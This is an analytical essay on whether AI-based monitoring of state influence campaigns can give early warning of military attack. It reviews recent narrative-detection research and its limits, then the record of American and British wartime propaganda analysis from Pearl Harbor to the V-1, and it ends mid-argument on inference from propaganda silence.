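# Can AI monitoring of influence operations give early warning of military attack?

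## Strategic warning, influence operations and how software watches for them

Governments that plan to use force often try to shape opinion first, at home and abroad. Firms that sell monitoring software, and some military researchers, conclude that this could provide early warning of an attack if a government's messaging surges beforehand and artificial intelligence can detect the surge across languages and platforms. Each condition needs separate evidence, because software may be very good at finding campaigns even if campaigns are poor predictors of attacks.

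In *Beyond Military Signals*, Theiss, a US Army staff sergeant, argues in detail that tracking influence operations can help warn of military action. Using data from EdgeTheory, a firm that sells tracking of online stories, Theiss compared the two weeks before each of six Chinese military exercises near Taiwan with two quiet two-week periods. Coordination among outlets rose before five of the six exercises. Theiss also holds that Russian stories about genocide in Ukraine shifted weeks to months before the decisive troop movements of early 2022, and that systematic tracking might have given policymakers more certainty sooner. The Taiwan data are weak evidence that tracking can warn of an attack, because all six cases were exercises. Theiss also rates as "indeterminate" whether the stories changed before the ships and aircraft moved, which is the most important question for warning.

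### What counts as a warning

Strategic warning is notice, days to months ahead, that an adversary is preparing or has decided to attack. Tactical warning is notice, minutes to days ahead, that a particular attack is about to begin or has begun, such as when a radar operator spots incoming bombers. The border between the two has moved over the decades. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) recounts that American intelligence agencies in the Cold War saw strategic warning as their own job and left tactical warning to the armed forces, which suited a time when the main fear was a Soviet nuclear strike. Some later writers put strategic warning at six months to two years. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes an "operational" level between strategic and tactical warning. It also recalls a planning session at which American officers argued for more than 90 minutes about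 what "unambiguous warning" meant without coming closer to agreement.

Narrative monitoring aims to give strategic warning. The value of a warning depends on its lead time, the interval between the warning and the attack, and on whether anyone with the power to act hears and believes it. Proctor quotes John Bird, a former US national intelligence officer for warning: "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment." Warnings that come too early also do harm, because people stop believing them when nothing happens (the cry-wolf effect).

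Strategic warning analysts work from lists of indicators, which are observable steps they expect an adversary to take before attacking, such as calling up reservists or building field hospitals near a border. A change in propaganda can also be an indicator. It is hard to distinguish signal, the evidence that points to a coming attack, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. Governments also call up reservists for exercises, and they denounce their neighbours even when they have no intention of invading them.

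### Why a campaign might come before an attack

An influence operation is an organised effort by a state or group to shape what an audience believes, openly or covertly. Much of this effort consists of coordinated narratives, in which many outlets or accounts together push the same story. These stories spread through state media, official statements by leaders and ministries, and covert accounts that post under false identities.

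Olivieri, Guadagno and colleagues use an older vocabulary for the same subject in *EWACS as a Backbone for Wargaming and Decision Support*. White propaganda declares its source and uses trustworthy information, black propaganda hides its origin and deceives, and grey propaganda falls between them. The colours do not match overt and covert channels neatly, since a foreign ministry can lie under its own name. For warning, the channel matters more than the colour. A leader who threatens war in public faces consequences if nothing follows, whereas a network of fake accounts can threaten war every week for years with almost none. Outsiders can also count every speech and state broadcast, but only those covert accounts that somebody has already found.

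There are good reasons to expect a link between influence campaigns and attacks. A government that plans a war needs a public willing to accept the hardship and a pretext, and the Russian claims of genocide that Theiss cites would be one. It also gains if its opponents quarrel. *Narrative Intelligence* (Stradinger, 2024) shows Russian outlets amplifying disputes inside NATO over aid to Ukraine, with Chinese outlets echoing them. Stradinger is the chief executive of EdgeTheory, so these are a vendor's examples, and they come from the middle of a war. But dividing an alliance is useful before a war, during one and when no war is planned, so a campaign with that aim need not change much as an attack approaches. A pretext is a more specific sign, but a government can manufacture one in days. Any government that relies on surprise also has a reason to keep its messaging steady before it attacks.

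### From posts to stories

Osavul, another vendor, describes the usual design of a monitoring system. The system collects posts from many platforms, builds a model of normal conversation and flags departures from it. People then judge what the departures mean, and the result goes to whoever must act. Osavul claims that this lets its customers intercept threats while they are still developing, but it offers no test results. However, each step can draw on published research, some of it very recent.

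Software can only analyse the messages it collects, so language models have changed collection less than any other step in monitoring. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) gathered 1.07 million messages posted between March and August 2025 by 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's posts. It started from six channels and followed the forwarding links, which led mostly to pro-Russian channels because mainstream outlets forward little. Even after a search meant to restore the balance, Israeli channels supplied only 5 per cent of the messages about Gaza and Iran, because the large Israeli outlets post in Hebrew and the collection covered only English and Russian. About a fifth of all messages held pictures or video without text. The collection would therefore have missed a surge in Hebrew posts or video clips.

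Language models have changed translation most. Monitors used to need a separate translation stage, or separate tools for each language. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *From Repetition to Recognition*, gave a language model the original texts, including news articles in Bulgarian, Hindi, Portuguese and Russian, and told it to write down each text's claims in English. All later steps ran in English, so an error in that first reading would carry through to them. The two people who checked the results saw only the English labels, so the study did not measure what the translation lost.

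The software next groups posts by meaning. It turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, even when they share no words or are in different languages. An analyst then decides how similar two posts must be to count as one story. In Stradinger's example, a search for the claim that Volodymyr Zelensky was no longer Ukraine's legitimate president returned over 450 items, and 89 remained after the user raised the similarity threshold to 84.7 per cent. Any later statement that the story "surged" therefore depends on the chosen threshold.

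Recent models also label the groups they form. Older software produced subject headings such as "climate", but a narrative label has to be a statement that a reader could accept or reject. This matters for warning because "our neighbour is about to attack us" is a pretext, while "the border" is only a subject. Upravitelev and colleagues compared two ways of producing such labels. One gathers similar claims into clusters; the other links claims in a network and looks for tightly connected communities. In a collection with two main topics, clustering at its default settings could leave one topic with only 2 per cent of the labels, so a monitoring centre could miss almost half of a campaign. The network method kept both topics, but 30 to 62 per cent of its labels were based on a single claim. Human checkers still recognised many of these as genuine disinformation narratives. A new pretext may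 well first appear in a single post, which a surge detector would miss. Language models judged the labels differently from the human checkers, so a person still needs to check them.

Cost stopped being a serious barrier to this kind of sorting some years ago. In *Generative AI and its Implications for Social Media Analysis*, a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Fredheim (2023) spent $130 to have GPT-4 assess the narratives in 650,000 posts. Fredheim grouped the posts, then sent the model the most common narratives in about 3,000 requests.

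Telling propaganda from partisan news has proved harder. *Automated multilingual detection of Pro-Kremlin propaganda in newspapers and Telegram posts* (Solopova, Popescu and colleagues, 2023) tested a classifier built on an earlier kind of language model. It scored 0.92, where 1 is perfect, on newspapers like those in its training data, but on French newspapers, which were new to it, it wrongly flagged 19 of 20 ordinary pro-Western articles. Even after the team added French newspapers to the training data, it scored 0.58 on Telegram posts, and it recovered to about 0.9 only once they trained it on Telegram posts as well. Current models process language far better, but that solves only part of the problem. The team had labelled each article by the outlet that published it, so the classifier learned which side an outlet was on. A sincere nationalist newspaper and a state campaign can also print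 the same sentence. Solopova and colleagues concluded that a clean separation was not entirely possible in wartime, when news from both sides may contain propaganda.

### Finding accounts that act together

Investigators look at groups of accounts because the text of one post rarely shows who is behind it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) treats it as a strong sign of inauthentic coordination when a cluster of accounts on X and TikTok shares the same complex narrative at the same moment. That is reasonable but limited, because news organisations do something similar every day. In the Telegram collection, a tenth of all forwards happened within about two minutes of the original post, and forwarding that quickly doesn't require coordination.

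Detectors are hard to test, since outsiders almost never know the full membership of a real campaign. Antonakaki and Ioannidis solved this by planting campaigns of their own in their stored data (nothing went out on Telegram itself). Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. A language model wrote ten ordinary posts a day for every channel as cover, plus one or four posts that pushed a fictional story. The detectors then scored each pair of channels by

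w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

where c is the number of matching pairs of posts and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts by the two channels. The division matters. Without it, large news channels ranked above the planted campaigns, because outlets that cover the same events inevitably publish similar things.

Each score in the table is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

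| Signal | What counts as a match | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared text | Same text within an hour | Copied posts: 1.00 | Reworded posts: 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | Same web address within an hour | Posts with a common link: 1.00 | Posts without one: no information |
| Timing | Posts in the same two-minute slots more often than chance | Posts within five minutes of each other: 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours: 0.42–0.54 |
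| Similar wording | Near-duplicate wording within six hours | Reworded stories with distinctive names: 0.86–0.93 | Campaigns of five channels: 0.63 |
| Similar meaning | Close embeddings within six hours, in either language | Four campaign posts per channel a day: 1.00 | One vague post per channel a day: 0.87–0.94 |

The first three rows list the classic signals, all of which an operator with a language model can evade at no cost by rewording the posts, staggering them and dropping the link. Newer models can also compare posts by meaning, and comparing meaning detected every loud campaign, including those that mixed Russian with English.

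The respectable figures in the last cell overstate the detector's performance. Ten campaign channels were mixed in with as many as 195 ordinary ones, and an analyst who examined the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one member of the campaign. To catch eight of the ten in the hardest case, the detector also had to flag 16.6 per cent of the ordinary channels, or roughly thirty. It wrongly flagged 27 per cent of the channels aligned with Iran, 29 per cent of those that relay open-source intelligence, and none of the Israeli ones. The pattern reversed for the wording detector in the weeks of war, when it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Channels that repeat the same few sources look like a campaign even if nobody directs them.

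An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), scored sources on timing, wording and meaning together and found that no single threshold worked on both platforms it covered. The Russian-language channel Rybar scored as less coordinated than it was because a measure of shared wording misses overlap between Russian and English.

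Language models may also make campaigns harder to distinguish from ordinary channels. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis replaced the ordinary Telegram channels in their data with simulated ones written by a language model, the background channels became about 40 times more alike in meaning and every detector failed. Real platforms have not reached that point, but they move a little closer each time an ordinary channel starts drafting its posts with a model. An adversary can also add generated decoys.

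### From a surge to an alarm

A surge is a rise in the volume of a narrative well above its own recent baseline. The usual measure is a surge score:

z = (today's volume − baseline mean) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the volume normally varies from day to day. A story that averages 40 posts a day with a standard deviation of 10, and gets 75 today, has a score of 3.5. If daily volumes followed a bell curve, a story would score above 3.1 by chance on about one day in a thousand.

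That threshold still produces frequent false surges when a monitor tracks many stories. If it checks 1,000 stories every day, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of crossing the threshold through ordinary fluctuation, it will record an average of one false surge a day, or about 365 a year, even if no government does anything. If the stories varied independently, about 63 per cent of days would have at least one false surge. In practice, one news event lifts dozens of stories together, so false surges cluster, which is also what an analyst expects to see in a coordinated campaign. A stricter threshold of 1 in 100,000 would reduce false surges to an average of one every hundred days, but it would also miss more of the quiet campaigns.

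Baselines drift as well. Between the two quiet fortnights that Theiss used, in March 2024 and September 2025, the number of items about Taiwan rose from 257 to 598, an increase of 133 per cent with no exercise to explain it. The later quiet fortnight was busier than the fortnights before two of the exercises of late 2024, which had 573 and 544 items. A monitor still set to the March 2024 level would have raised a false alarm. Theiss recommends resetting the baseline at least every six months, but with more frequent resets, a campaign that builds slowly enough becomes part of its own baseline.

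Volume also follows events, whoever causes them. The largest exercise-related jump in the number of sources that Theiss reports for 2024, from 57 to 163, came in the fortnight when Taiwan inaugurated a new president, and the count includes independent newspapers, which cover inaugurations without prompting from Beijing. In Fredheim's data, hostile messages about NATO peaked with Vladimir Putin's speech announcing mobilisation in September 2022, seven months into the war. In the Telegram collection of Antonakaki and Ioannidis, messages about Gaza and Iran reached ten times their usual daily number on 13 June 2025, the first day of the war between Israel and Iran, so the peak gave no advance notice of the attack. This is a weak test of the claim, since the count included every message on the subject and left out Hebrew and Persian, the languages of the two states at war. But it does show that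 the biggest surges are usually people reacting to something that has already happened.

An alarm then goes to an analyst, who has to work out why the number changed. Language models now help by summarising the posts behind an alarm, but a summary is already an interpretation. Theiss counts phrases in EdgeTheory's briefs, such as "punitive signaling", as evidence that the mood had shifted before an exercise, but these phrases are a person's or a model's interpretation of the posts. Copple, following the strategist Thomas Mahnken, describes four steps in warning: agencies must collect evidence of the enemy's action, analysts must interpret it correctly, decision-makers must choose to act, and they must choose the right action. Better software helps mainly with collection and somewhat with interpretation.

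### Two ways to be wrong

A false surge is a rise in the number caused by chance or ordinary news when no campaign exists. A false warning occurs when the campaign is real but no attack follows. Better detectors can reduce false surges but not false warnings, which result from the adversary's behaviour and would occur even if the software worked perfectly.

An influence campaign can occur without an invasion, as one did in Estonia in 2007. The government announced that it would move the Bronze Soldier, a Soviet war memorial, out of the centre of Tallinn. According to Olivieri and colleagues, Russian officials, state media and protesters all took up the same talking points, false reports spread that workers had cut the statue to pieces, and three days of riots and twenty-two days of cyberattacks followed. A monitor could have correctly flagged the campaign, but its operators would have been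 wrong if they had told Estonia's government to expect an invasion. Olivieri and colleagues also judge that the operation was close to its peak before anyone identified it, which would have left little time for a warning.

Three quantities describe how well a monitor performs. The detection rate is the share of real attacks that it flags beforehand. The false-alarm rate is the share of periods without an attack in which it raises an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are followed by an attack, and it matters most to a minister who has just received an alarm. A monitor can have a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate but still have low precision, because precision also depends on the base rate, which is how often attacks happen among the cases being monitored. Attacks are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate over many quiet weeks can produce more false alarms than true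 ones.

None of the monitoring studies above reports these figures for military attacks. Theiss comes nearest, with six exercises and two quiet fortnights, but two quiet fortnights are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. A monitor that raised a false alarm in half of all quiet fortnights would still have a one-in-four chance of raising none in either. Theiss also used the same two fortnights to define what "quiet" looked like, so they are not an independent test.

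### Who believes in the alarm

The confident view belongs mainly to those who build or use the software. Osavul advertises "preemptive intelligence", and Stradinger calls narrative tracking critical for early indications and warnings. Both claims come from vendors, and neither is supported by a record of attacks foreseen. Theiss shares the confidence but more cautiously presents the findings as signs of higher risk, not as predictions. Olivieri and colleagues, two of whom work for the defence company Leonardo, propose an early warning system for the information space but say they have not shown it to be effective. Garcia and Giordano (2026), in *Irregular Warfare, Part Two*, published by the US National Defense University, want the American military to set up a standing centre to assess AI-enabled influence operations continuously. They are worried about how such operations affect morale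 and alliances, and do not examine whether they come before attacks.

Other analysts accept that the campaigns are visible but doubt that they reveal much about intent. According to an essay in Small Wars Journal, analysts map activity precisely, but intent often stays unclear until the action itself appears. Copple's scepticism extends to every kind of warning. Copple thinks the mistake is waiting for certainty, and that military planners should learn to act on ambiguous evidence. That view could lend some support to narrative monitoring, since a weak indicator may still be worth adding to others, but it doesn't support treating a surge as an alarm on its own.

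A third group worries more about false alarms than about missed campaigns. Its standard example is Operation RYAN, a Soviet intelligence programme of the 1980s that collected signs of a coming Western nuclear strike when none was planned. Software adds the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Proposals for using narrative monitors make this worry more concrete. Theiss recommends that a surge in Chinese stories should itself trigger American counter-messaging within 24 hours. If China ran a similar monitor, it would register that response as a coordinated surge of hostile narratives. This could happen even if the original surge was a false alarm.

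## American monitoring of enemy radio, 1941 to 1945

Governments searched each other's propaganda for signs of war long before they had computers. In the 1930s they began broadcasting to foreign listeners on short wave. Germany's short-wave transmitting power rose from 4 kilowatts in 1930 to 280 in 1940, according to Mercado's *FBIS Against the Axis, 1941-1945*. The United States was slow to start listening. In February 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt released $150,000 from an emergency fund for a Foreign Broadcast Monitoring Service. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated American radio, ran the service from an old garage in Washington.

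The founders of the American monitoring service had aims similar to those of modern monitoring vendors. *Foreign Broadcast Information Service History Part I* (Roop, 1969), an official CIA history, quotes a letter in which Harold Graves, the service's first senior administrator, planned to classify and tabulate references in the broadcasts so that analysts could follow "trends and shifts". In late 1942 the FCC's chairman told an audience in Detroit that the analysts plotted "fever charts" of enemy propaganda lines. The analysts worked mainly from state media and official speeches, so their record is a poor guide to how well monitoring covert accounts would work.

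The claim that this work gave early warning is almost as old as the service. On 26 August 1941 the Heinl Radio Business Letter (1941), a trade newsletter, described the service and claimed that "almost every move is presaged by shifts in propaganda treatment". It said that a change of tone had given the first indication that Germany was about to invade the Soviet Union and that Japan intended to occupy Indochina. The service itself can hardly have issued those warnings, because Germany invaded in June, Japan moved into southern Indochina in July, and Roop judges that the useful material the service gave officials before August was "practically negligible". Somebody else may have noticed the change of tone in time, or the staff may have found it afterwards, when they knew what to look for.

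### The report of 6 December 1941

On Saturday 6 December 1941 the service issued its first weekly review of foreign broadcasts. The analysts wrote that "Japanese radio intensifies still further its defiant, hostile tone". Comment on the United States was bitter and had increased, and Tokyo was broadcasting it to Latin America and Southeast Asia as well as to North America. The analysts also noted that the Japanese had mixed threats with appeals for peace in earlier periods of tension in the Pacific, but now "Radio Tokyo makes no peace appeals". The next morning Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor.

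The missing peace appeals could distinguish this crisis from earlier ones that had passed without war with the United States. A hostile tone and a rising volume had accompanied those crises too. A surge score of the kind described earlier would have registered the extra comment, but not the missing appeals unless somebody had already decided to count them. Roop dates the service's first Japanese recordings to mid-April 1941, so the analysts had perhaps only two earlier crises in their own files for comparison.

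If the review had reached the naval commander in Hawaii that same afternoon, he would have learned that Japan's government had stopped trying to sound conciliatory. This was equally consistent with an attack on Hawaii, Malaya or the Philippines, and also with a government that expected its negotiations in Washington to fail and wanted to blame the Americans. The review gave no place, date or means of attack. The commander had too few long-range aircraft to search the whole ocean, so he needed to know where to send them. He already knew that war was close, because the Chief of Naval Operations had sent him a formal war warning on 27 November.

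The review had little chance of reaching him. In May, Graves had expected translations of Japanese broadcasts to take three or four days to reach commanders in Hawaii. The service had improved since then, but it still sent its publications mainly to a mailing list of government offices. The review was correct as a strategic warning, since Japan attacked American, British and other territory across the Pacific within hours. It came about a day before the attacks and contained no tactical warning.

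The working conditions behind the review were poor. In the summer of 1941 Tokyo was broadcasting for 41 hours a day in 16 languages, over several transmissions at once, and the Washington office could only sample the recordings. In late September the service moved its three Japanese linguists to a farmhouse near Portland, Oregon, where reception was better but still bad. The head of the Portland post wrote on 11 October that Tokyo seemed to have aimed its broadcasts to Hawaii "more accurately", so his engineers could no longer pick them up. He suspected that they mostly repeated other programmes. Later that month he reported that his Japanese staff had "no sense of urgency" because the broadcasts were so stereotyped. Routine hostility had made the listeners less attentive, as repeated false alarms would.

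The review alone does not show that the analysts could predict an attack. It was the first of its series, so there are no earlier issues to show how often they reported a hostile turn and nothing followed. Mercado, who worked for the service's successor, calls it the first analytic report, although Roop shows that the analysts had already issued special bulletins and daily analyses. People remember this one because Japan attacked the next day. The weekly reviews survive for 1941 to 1944, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, but the United States and Japan were already at war when every later issue was written, so those issues cannot show how often Radio Tokyo would have turned hostile in peacetime without an attack.

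European broadcasts before the war give mixed evidence on whether propaganda warns of military action. Germany appealed by radio to Austrians to join the Reich before it annexed their country in 1938. Italy broadcast inflammatory Arabic programmes to British territories in the Near East, but that campaign ended in an Anglo-Italian accord the same year.

### Signals, noise and the missing fleet

The best-known explanation of the surprise is that American officials had the right evidence but could not pick it out from everything else. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, made this argument in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She called the relevant evidence "signals" and the rest "noise", terms she took from communications engineering. Much of this noise, unlike static, consisted of accurate reports about things that Japan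 was doing or might well have done next.

American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages since 1940, under the name Magic, but it was hard to tell from them that Japan would attack Hawaii. For the seven weeks before the attack, the contents of the Department of Defense's *The "Magic" Background of Pearl Harbor, Volume IV* list 14 entries on intelligence that Japanese officials sought or sent about Hawaii, 16 on the Philippines and eight on the Panama Canal. The Hawaii entries include requests for regular reports on ship movements and a message about defensive balloons, which look like preparations for a raid when read alone. In early December Tokyo ordered its offices in London, Hong Kong, Singapore and Manila to destroy their code machines, which suggested war with Britain and an attack on the Philippines. Meanwhile, a Japanese military attaché discounted any immediate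 possibility of war with America.

Which of these messages seemed important depended on what people expected. American commanders expected Japan to strike south, towards the oil and rubber of Southeast Asia, and much of the evidence supported them because Japan was about to do so. In late November the Chief of Naval Operations warned of a surprise attack on the Philippines, and a few days later the president ordered reconnaissance of Japanese forces around Thailand. A foreword to Wohlstetter's book calls the danger "a poverty of expectations", a fixation on a few threats that are familiar rather than likely. Israeli analysts made a similar mistake in 1973, when they were convinced that Egypt would not attack.

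Earlier alerts made matters worse. The army in Hawaii had gone on full alert in June 1940, and Washington had sent further warnings in July and October 1941, but each time no attack on Hawaii followed. General Walter Short, the army commander there, believed the warning of 27 November and took it as a reason to guard against sabotage. He had his aircraft parked close together in rows, where sentries could watch them more easily, and this increased the damage when the Japanese attacked.

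Wohlstetter also explained why such failures later look inexcusable. Once people know the outcome, they can pick out the messages that pointed to it and forget the rest. The radio review of 6 December illustrates this. If Japan had attacked only Malaya, historians could quote the same sentences as a warning of that attack. If the negotiations had produced a settlement, the lack of peace appeals would look like a bargaining tactic, and probably nobody would quote it.

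The main challenge to Wohlstetter is that the Americans never had a decisive signal to find. Kahn (1991), in *The Intelligence Failures of Pearl Harbor*, argued that the failure lay more in collection than in analysis. The Americans were reading diplomatic messages, but Japan had not told its diplomats in Washington about the plan. The Americans could not read enough of the navy's operational code to learn where the carriers were going, and they had no spy in the Japanese command. They also did not translate some of the messages about Hawaii until after the attack. Northridge's *Pearl Harbor*, an article in a CIA journal, describes the Japanese fleet's presence as "totally unsuspected", though it puts much of the blame on national stereotypes and wishful thinking.

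One episode shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. Naval analysts who could not read a coded message could still study who was transmitting, from where and how often, a technique called traffic analysis. During the war scares of February and July 1941, parts of the Japanese navy moved away from home while the carriers stayed behind and largely disappeared from the radio traffic. *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* (1998), a student journal article that follows Kahn, traces a later mistake to this pattern. When the carriers fell silent again in late November, analysts assumed that they were in home waters, but they were crossing the Pacific. The evidence was missing, as Kahn holds, but analysts had also inferred the carriers' location from two earlier cases.

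The political scientist Erik Dahl extended the challenge in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers had learned the target and approximate date of the attack and the fleet was waiting. Dahl argues that general warnings seldom lead anyone to prevent an attack, and that commanders act when they have specific intelligence about an operation and are willing to listen to it. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* takes a middle position and attributes the failure to both gaps in knowledge and poor assessment of the signs officials had.

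Separating strategic from tactical warning resolves most of the disagreement. Washington had plenty of evidence that war was coming, and Wohlstetter's account of how that evidence became confused is persuasive. Kahn and Dahl have the better case on tactical warning, since the evidence lacked the specific fact that Japan would raid Hawaii on a particular Sunday. In narrative monitoring, software that sorts messages faster and in more languages should help if the problem is noise, but if the problem is a missing fact, it will help only when the messages contain that fact. Japan's ambassador in Washington did not know the target, and there is no reason to think that Radio Tokyo's scriptwriters did, so even perfect analysis of their broadcasts would not have revealed it.

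*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a later mathematical paper that revisits Pearl Harbor, describes an analyst's choice between alerting a decision-maker now and waiting to learn more. Waiting has a particular weakness when the evidence is propaganda, because further broadcasts may make the analyst surer that a government is hostile without revealing where or when it will attack.

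### Inferring plans from Nazi propaganda

The monitoring service did much more work on Germany. From January 1943 its German section produced a weekly intelligence report on Nazi propaganda, based on transcripts of short-wave broadcasts and on summaries of German domestic programmes that monitors in Britain had heard. After the war the political scientist Alexander George, also at RAND, tested the analysts' inferences against what German records and officials revealed. *Prediction of Political Action by Means of Propaganda Analysis* (George, 1956) outlined the problem, and a book with 20 case studies followed in 1959.

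George had to reconstruct the analysts' reasoning as well as check their results, because they had often written down a conclusion without all the steps behind it. German leaders formed expectations about the war, chose a policy or planned an action, and then gave their propagandists a goal that would support it. That goal shaped the broadcasts. The analysts heard only the broadcasts, so they had to infer the goal first, then the leaders' expectations, and finally the action the leaders had in mind.

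In an invented example, German home radio stops promising a decisive summer victory and starts praising endurance. The most likely goal is to lower the public's hopes. A government would want that if it expected a hard summer, and if it did, it may have no great offensive planned. But the leaders could also be lowering hopes to make a planned offensive seem more impressive, or because the last one had gone badly. At each step, the analyst has to test such alternative explanations against what else is known, including the military situation and the propagandists' habits.

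Errors build up along the chain. If an analyst has an 80 per cent chance of getting each of three independent steps right, the chance of getting all three right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. An inference about a campaign's goal is therefore safer than one about an attack. George also recognised a direct method, which infers an action from a feature of the propaganda because the two have occurred together before. A surge alarm uses this method. It avoids the long chain, but it stops working when the propagandist changes tactics, and the analyst cannot tell from the method why it failed.

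George checked each inference against the historical record to judge whether it was accurate. He could not score some of them because the record did not settle the matter. The CIA's *Propaganda Analysis, by Alexander L. George*, an internal review of the book, makes clear that the accuracy rate covers only the inferences that could be scored. If the record settled 60 of 100 inferences and showed that 48 were right, the analysts would score 80 per cent, but their accuracy across all 100 could be anywhere from 48 to 88 per cent, depending on how many of the other 40 were right.

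Even a very good score would be limited evidence that propaganda analysis can predict an attack, because many of the inferences concerned what German leaders thought or wanted at the time. Vague inferences are easier to confirm than precise ones, and George judged them already knowing how the war had gone. The test had no comparison group, such as well-informed newspaper readers who answered the same questions without studying the broadcasts. Germany was at war throughout, so the score cannot show how often similar reasoning would raise false alarms in peacetime. George concluded only that propaganda analysis could be a diagnostic tool for certain kinds of inference, and that its techniques could be improved.

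The study remains valuable because George had access to the other side's files. Most tests of warning methods compare a prediction with what happened. George could also compare the prediction with what the leaders had been thinking, so he could tell a sound inference from a lucky one. Anyone monitoring Chinese or Russian narratives today has no such records, and may not have them for decades.

The method also differed from modern monitoring because much of it depended on slight changes in wording and on differences between what the propagandists told different audiences. The presence or absence of a single phrase could matter more than how often it occurred. George faulted the service for neglecting counts where they would have helped, and the CIA reviewer thought the useful question was how to combine the two approaches for each intelligence problem. Software that groups posts by similar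 meaning is good for counting, but it may put "we will retaliate" and "we will soon retaliate" into the same group, even though the added "soon" could be exactly what a wartime analyst was looking for. A language model can compare the two phrases if somebody asks it to.

The US Army defined propaganda analysis in a 1955 field manual but abandoned or played down many of the wartime techniques, according to *Propanal* (Terrazas, 2021), a study of Army doctrine. More recent manuals have largely dropped the term in favour of "adversary information analysis".

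### Goebbels's promises of retaliation

The most impressive case in George's book was the work of British analysts. During 1943, as Allied bombers destroyed German cities, Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, and other Nazi leaders promised their public that Germany would retaliate. The British wanted to know whether Germany really had a weapon to retaliate with, and if so when it would use it.

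The analysts began with the rule that German domestic propaganda would not deliberately mislead the German people about an increase in German power, because a government that promises rescue and fails to deliver damages the morale it was trying to protect. Sustained promises of retaliation therefore meant that the leaders believed they had some kind of new weapon, though they could still be wrong about how well it would work.

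The analysts estimated that German leaders expected the weapon to be ready in early 1944. They assumed that Goebbels would avoid making a promise too far ahead of the day he could fulfil it, because an unkept promise would hurt him, and they took three months as the longest period he would allow himself. They then worked out the date from when the promises appeared and how their wording changed.

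The first V-1 flying bombs fell on London in June 1944, a week after the Allied landings in Normandy. This confirmed that the weapon was real, but it came months later than the analysts had estimated because Allied bombing and technical trouble had delayed the programme. The analysts had correctly inferred what the Germans expected in 1943, but those expectations were too optimistic. The estimate was therefore much less useful for warning Londoners when the attack would come. A leader's words can reveal at most what the leader expects, and even an attacker may not know when the attack will begin.

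Other people heard the same promises and drew the opposite conclusion. Time's *The Enemy* reported that British readers, used to stories of secret weapons, "smiled tolerantly" when London papers put a threat from Goebbels on the front page, and that two of the papers called it pure propaganda. Such doubt was reasonable, since most of these threats had come to nothing. The same article noted that informed Britons did believe in a new long-range weapon. British intelligence had reports from agents and photographs of the test site at Peenemünde, which the Royal Air Force bombed in August 1943, so the propaganda analysts were adding to an existing suspicion. American analysts at the FCC studied the same campaign but did less well than the British.

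The inference worked because the promise went to a domestic audience that would remember it, it came from a man whose habits the analysts had studied for years, and he stood to lose something by breaking it. Goebbels was still managing the hopes it had raised after the first attacks. The German Propaganda Archive's introduction to his July 1944 article, *The Question of Revenge*, notes that he was optimistic but realised Germans could come to expect too much of the V-1. A covert account meets none of these conditions, though an official statement today may meet some.

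### Looking at the wrong coast

In November 1942 American and British troops landed in Morocco and Algeria. The Allies had wanted to learn from German propaganda whether the enemy expected the landings, but the FCC's analysts failed to provide a useful answer.

According to the CIA review, the British analysts had received guidance to look for signs of German concern about North Africa, but the American analysts had not. The Americans kept looking for German attitudes to a second front across the English Channel or in northern Europe, which the public was debating at the time. They may have interpreted those broadcasts correctly. Their mistake resembled that of the commanders in 1941, who had searched hard for an attack where they expected one.

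Secrecy makes this difficult to avoid. Telling a civilian agency's radio analysts to watch for mentions of Algeria would have given them a strong hint about the largest Allied operation of the year. When planners protect an operation by limiting who knows about it, they also limit who can search for leaks. Defenders have less of this problem because they have no plan of attack to hide, but they still choose which countries and stories to watch.

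Software eases one part of this problem, because a modern system can follow stories about every coast at once without anyone revealing which one matters. But the more stories it follows, the more false surges it finds. Someone must still decide which surges deserve attention, and that person's expectations can also affect the choice.

In 1942 the Germans did not foresee the Allied landings in North Africa, so the correct answer to the Allies' question was that German propaganda contained no sign of concern about the region. But it would also have contained none if the Germans had known about the plan and kept quiet while they prepared a defence. Even with the right instructions, an analyst would have had to decide whether the Germans were unaware of the plan or hiding what they knew.

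### When leaders keep quiet

George discussed the possibility that leaders may forgo preparatory propaganda because it would reveal their plans. This weakens the case for using propaganda as a warning, since a government can wait until the first day of fighting to justify its attack. Governments that expect foreign analysts to be listening have even more reason to wait. Some recent attacks came without preparatory propaganda.

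Silence on enemy radio can sometimes be informative. In the spring of 1942, many Americans believed that Japanese agents in Hawaii were in constant radio contact with Tokyo. When Mauna Loa erupted on the island of Hawaii, military censors kept the news out of the American press. Roop recounts that the monitoring service's analysts found no mention of the eruption on Japanese radio. Tokyo had gleefully reported a minor eruption in the Philippines as a sign of divine anger at the Americans. Japanese propagandists would almost certainly have used the larger eruption if they had known about it, so their silence was good evidence that they had not heard.

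Before an attack the incentives are reversed, since a government that knows most about the plan has most reason to say nothing. How much an analyst should conclude from silence depends on how common silence is in each situation:

new odds of attack = old odds × (chance of silence before an attack / chance of silence when none is coming)

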